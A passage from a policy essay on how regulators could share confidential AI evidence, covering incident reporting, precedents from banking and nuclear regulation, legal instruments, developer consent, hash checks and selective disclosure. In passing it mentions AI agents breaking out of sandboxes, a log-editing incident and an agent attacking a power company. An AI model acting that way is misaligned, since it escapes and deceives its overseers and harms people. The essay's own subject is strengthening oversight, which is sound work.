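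Rivalry and security concerns make each of these problems worse. An incident report might reveal how well a country's models can attack computer networks, which its rivals would want to know. Nuclear regulators have handled part of this problem by separating safety from security. The IAEA keeps reports of lost and stolen nuclear material in a separate database. An AI pool could likewise accept the cause of an incident, how staff detected it and how long that took, but leave out working attack methods. Safety and security are harder to separate in AI, because when an agent breaks out of a sandbox, the attack method may be the cause of the incident.

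### Does pooling need a crisis first?

During the European debt crisis, supervisors pooled confidential figures on banks' lending, even though a leak could have been very damaging. If news had leaked in 2011 that a large bank had lent heavily to Greece, its depositors and lenders might have pulled their money within hours. Hsu recalls that the shared report was the only way for authorities to see the whole picture. An organization that hosts pooled data can evidently keep such secrets, at least among a small group with similar interests. Anyone who argues that AI evidence is too sensitive to share therefore has to explain how it differs from the banks' data.

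But bank data become much less sensitive as they age, because a bank's exposure from last year may no longer exist. In AI, a training method can stay valuable for years, and questions about making a virus stay dangerous for as long as the virus does. An AI pool would therefore need stricter limits on what it collected, and could not assume that old files were safe to release.

The banking example also suggests that early action is hard to achieve. Supervisors built the Data Hub after the financial collapse of 2008, the drug programme followed thalidomide, and the nuclear treaties followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Tissot and Bese Goksu list political support as the first lesson of the banking project, and leaders rarely give that support to a reporting form when there is no crisis. The Hugging Face intrusion alarmed many people in 2026, but it did far less damage than the 2008 collapse.

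Still, the supervisors of 2008 had a head start because a few colleagues had already tested the table. AI regulators could run a similar test with little effort. Two of them could agree on ten questions about incidents, answer them separately from their own files, and compare only the answers that their laws let them share. They would learn which questions they understood differently, and would have a tested form ready if a disaster made governments willing to use it.

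### Legal instruments for sharing

Governments and developers could use four instruments, and only some of them need new legislation.

| Instrument | What it would allow | Does it need new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality arrangement under Article 78(5) | The Commission exchanges files with a foreign regulator | Not in the EU, but the other country may need one to guarantee secrecy |
| Wider sharing clause | A regulator sends files to a named institute, international organisation or assessor | Yes, separately in each jurisdiction |
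| Host body | One organisation stores the files and compares them | Not to set it up by memorandum, but contributors need the power to share, and new legal immunities would normally require a treaty or host-country law |
| Developer's consent | The developer gives an assessor a copy, or lets a regulator do so | Usually not |

Competition law shows how governments can move from weaker information-sharing agreements to stronger ones. Under its 1991 agreement with the United States, the EU could discuss cases but generally could not pass on companies' confidential documents without their permission. Its later agreement with Switzerland, in force since 2014, lets the two authorities exchange some evidence without the company's consent and limits how the recipient may use it. The EU and Switzerland have similar competition rules and close economic ties, which made the agreement easier to reach.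 An AI agreement between the EU and South Korea would be a more plausible start than one that also included China and the United States.

A wider sharing clause would help assessors most because it could name them as recipients, but it would also be the slowest to spread because each jurisdiction would have to adopt its own. If California added the UN panel to SB 53's list, the panel could receive Californian reports but nothing from New York, Brussels or Beijing. A host body would have little to store without such clauses, so governments would need to amend their laws before they founded one or at the same time.

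### Developer consent

A developer can avoid most of these obstacles by giving an assessor the same file it gave the regulator, because the secrecy rules in California and the EU don't bind developers. The two would need only a contract that set out who could read the file, what the assessor could publish and when the assessor had to delete it.

Joint testing by the British and American AI institutes provides a precedent. In late 2024 they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, with the companies' agreement, and published their findings. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion also depended on OpenAI's permission. In both cases outsiders learned information that wasn't in any public document, and readers got a report that the company hadn't written.

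Regulators can also share confidential information when the company consents. Companies proposing an international merger routinely sign waivers so that the authorities reviewing it can exchange confidential documents. The Commission has the same treaty duty of professional secrecy in merger cases as in AI cases, so a developer could probably sign a similar waiver for its Model Report. A waiver would work less well in California, where Cal OES would still be bound by SB 53's list of recipients and the rule on selective disclosure.

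Merging companies sign confidentiality waivers because they want a quicker decision. An international assessor has no approval to offer, so a developer would have to cooperate out of public spirit, concern for its reputation or a wish to correct what it considers a mistake in a draft. Governments could give developers a stronger incentive by asking about such cooperation when they buy AI services.

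#### Checking that the files match

An assessor who gets a file from a developer needs to know that it matches the filed version, which can draw a fine if it is false. A hash would make this easy to check. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and with a good function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same string.

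The developer would send its Model Report to both the AI Office and the assessor. The office would run the hash function on its copy and send the resulting string to the assessor, who would compare it with the string from their own copy. If the strings matched, the files would match too, and the office would not have to send the report itself. The developer would have to agree to the check in advance. If the file was very short, such as a four-item incident report, the developer should also add a long random number to it. Otherwise, someone who saw the string could test guesses about the contents until one matched.

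A matching hash proves only that both readers have the same document. If the developer left a bad trial out of the Model Report, both copies would omit it.

#### Selective consent

Developers will be more willing to share good results than bad ones. Suppose five of them run the novice study, and their models raise the share of tasks that novices complete correctly by 2, 5, 10, 15 and 30 percentage points. The average increase is 12.4 points. If the two developers with the highest figures refuse to share them, the assessor gets an average of 5.7 and underestimates how much the models help novices by more than half.

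Assessors could reduce this bias by asking for consent before the tests begin. A developer that had promised to share every novice study for two years could still back out, but everyone would know. Assessors should also publish which companies they asked and which refused. A refusal doesn't show that the results were bad, but readers need to know that some results are missing.

A company's consent has legal limits too. It cannot waive the privacy rights of people who took part in its tests, or release classified results from work with a government. Export controls may cover some technical details, and contracts with outside testers may also require the testers' agreement. A developer can remove most of this material and still share its scores, sample sizes and methods.

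### Existing steps towards an exchange

The closest thing to an international group of AI regulators is a network of government institutes that test AI models, though most of its members don't regulate anything. Ten members, including Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States, launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member.

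For their first joint exercise, some of the institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. This was a sensible choice because it let them compare methods without exchanging secrets, but it did not test whether they could protect a developer's confidential files. The institutes could use the network to agree on common test methods, which an assessor needs before comparing results from different countries. To pool confidential results as well, the network would need an agreement like the Data Hub's memorandum and members with the legal power to sign it.

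In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria that cover details such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. It distinguishes an incident, which causes harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. The log-editing case would count as a hazard, so regulators that used both terms could record near misses without treating them as injuries. The framework is voluntary, so it does not require governments to collect or share reports. If regulators adopted it, their forms would be compatible, but they would still have different thresholds for when a developer must fill one in.

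The United States and China together have the most frontier AI developers, and in September 2026 the US government announced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. The channel suits urgent warnings. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power company in the other, officials would want to establish quickly that no government had ordered it. They could do so without disclosing how the developer trained the agent, which makes agreement easier.

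International assessors would normally learn nothing from such a warning unless one of the governments published it. After each case, the two countries could publish a short statement giving the type of incident, its cause if known, and whether the agent caused harm. Both already take part in a reactor reporting system that publishes digests. The two countries would first have to agree on which AI incidents to report, and that definition would be useful to other governments even if the messages stayed secret.
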